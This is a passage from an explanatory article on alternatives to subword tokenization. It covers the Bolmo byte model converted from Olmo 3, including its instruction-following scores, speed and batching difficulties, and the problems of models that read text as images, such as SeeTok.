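Minixhofer and colleagues think the main obstacle for byte models is investment. Researchers usually compare a new byte model with a subword model trained in the same way, but the leading subword models also benefit from constant improvements in data and training methods. A byte model trained from scratch would have to keep up with these. Converting an existing subword model into a byte model avoids part of the problem. When Minixhofer and colleagues added to Bolmo the changes that instruction training had made to Olmo 3's main layers, Bolmo's score for following instructions rose from 31.1% to 67.4% without further training, compared with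 66.9% for the instruction-trained Olmo 3.

Speed is less of an obstacle than it was for ByT5. Bolmo generates about 125 bytes per second, compared with 150 for Olmo 3, and would be faster than Olmo 3 with groups of about 6.6 bytes. Those figures are for one request at a time, but a large service processes many together. Requests with the same number of groups can contain different numbers of bytes, which makes them harder to process together efficiently. Using bytes also favours English, whose letters have the shortest codes in UTF-8.

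When a model reads text as images, the result can depend on the software that draws the text, and a long text has to be split across several images. The model may misread a word that is split between two images, and it will almost certainly make errors if a letter is split. SeeTok's lower score on academic questions suggests that training is also a problem, because its model had learned most of what it knew from ordinary text. Xing and colleagues expect that closing the gap would take similar training on images.
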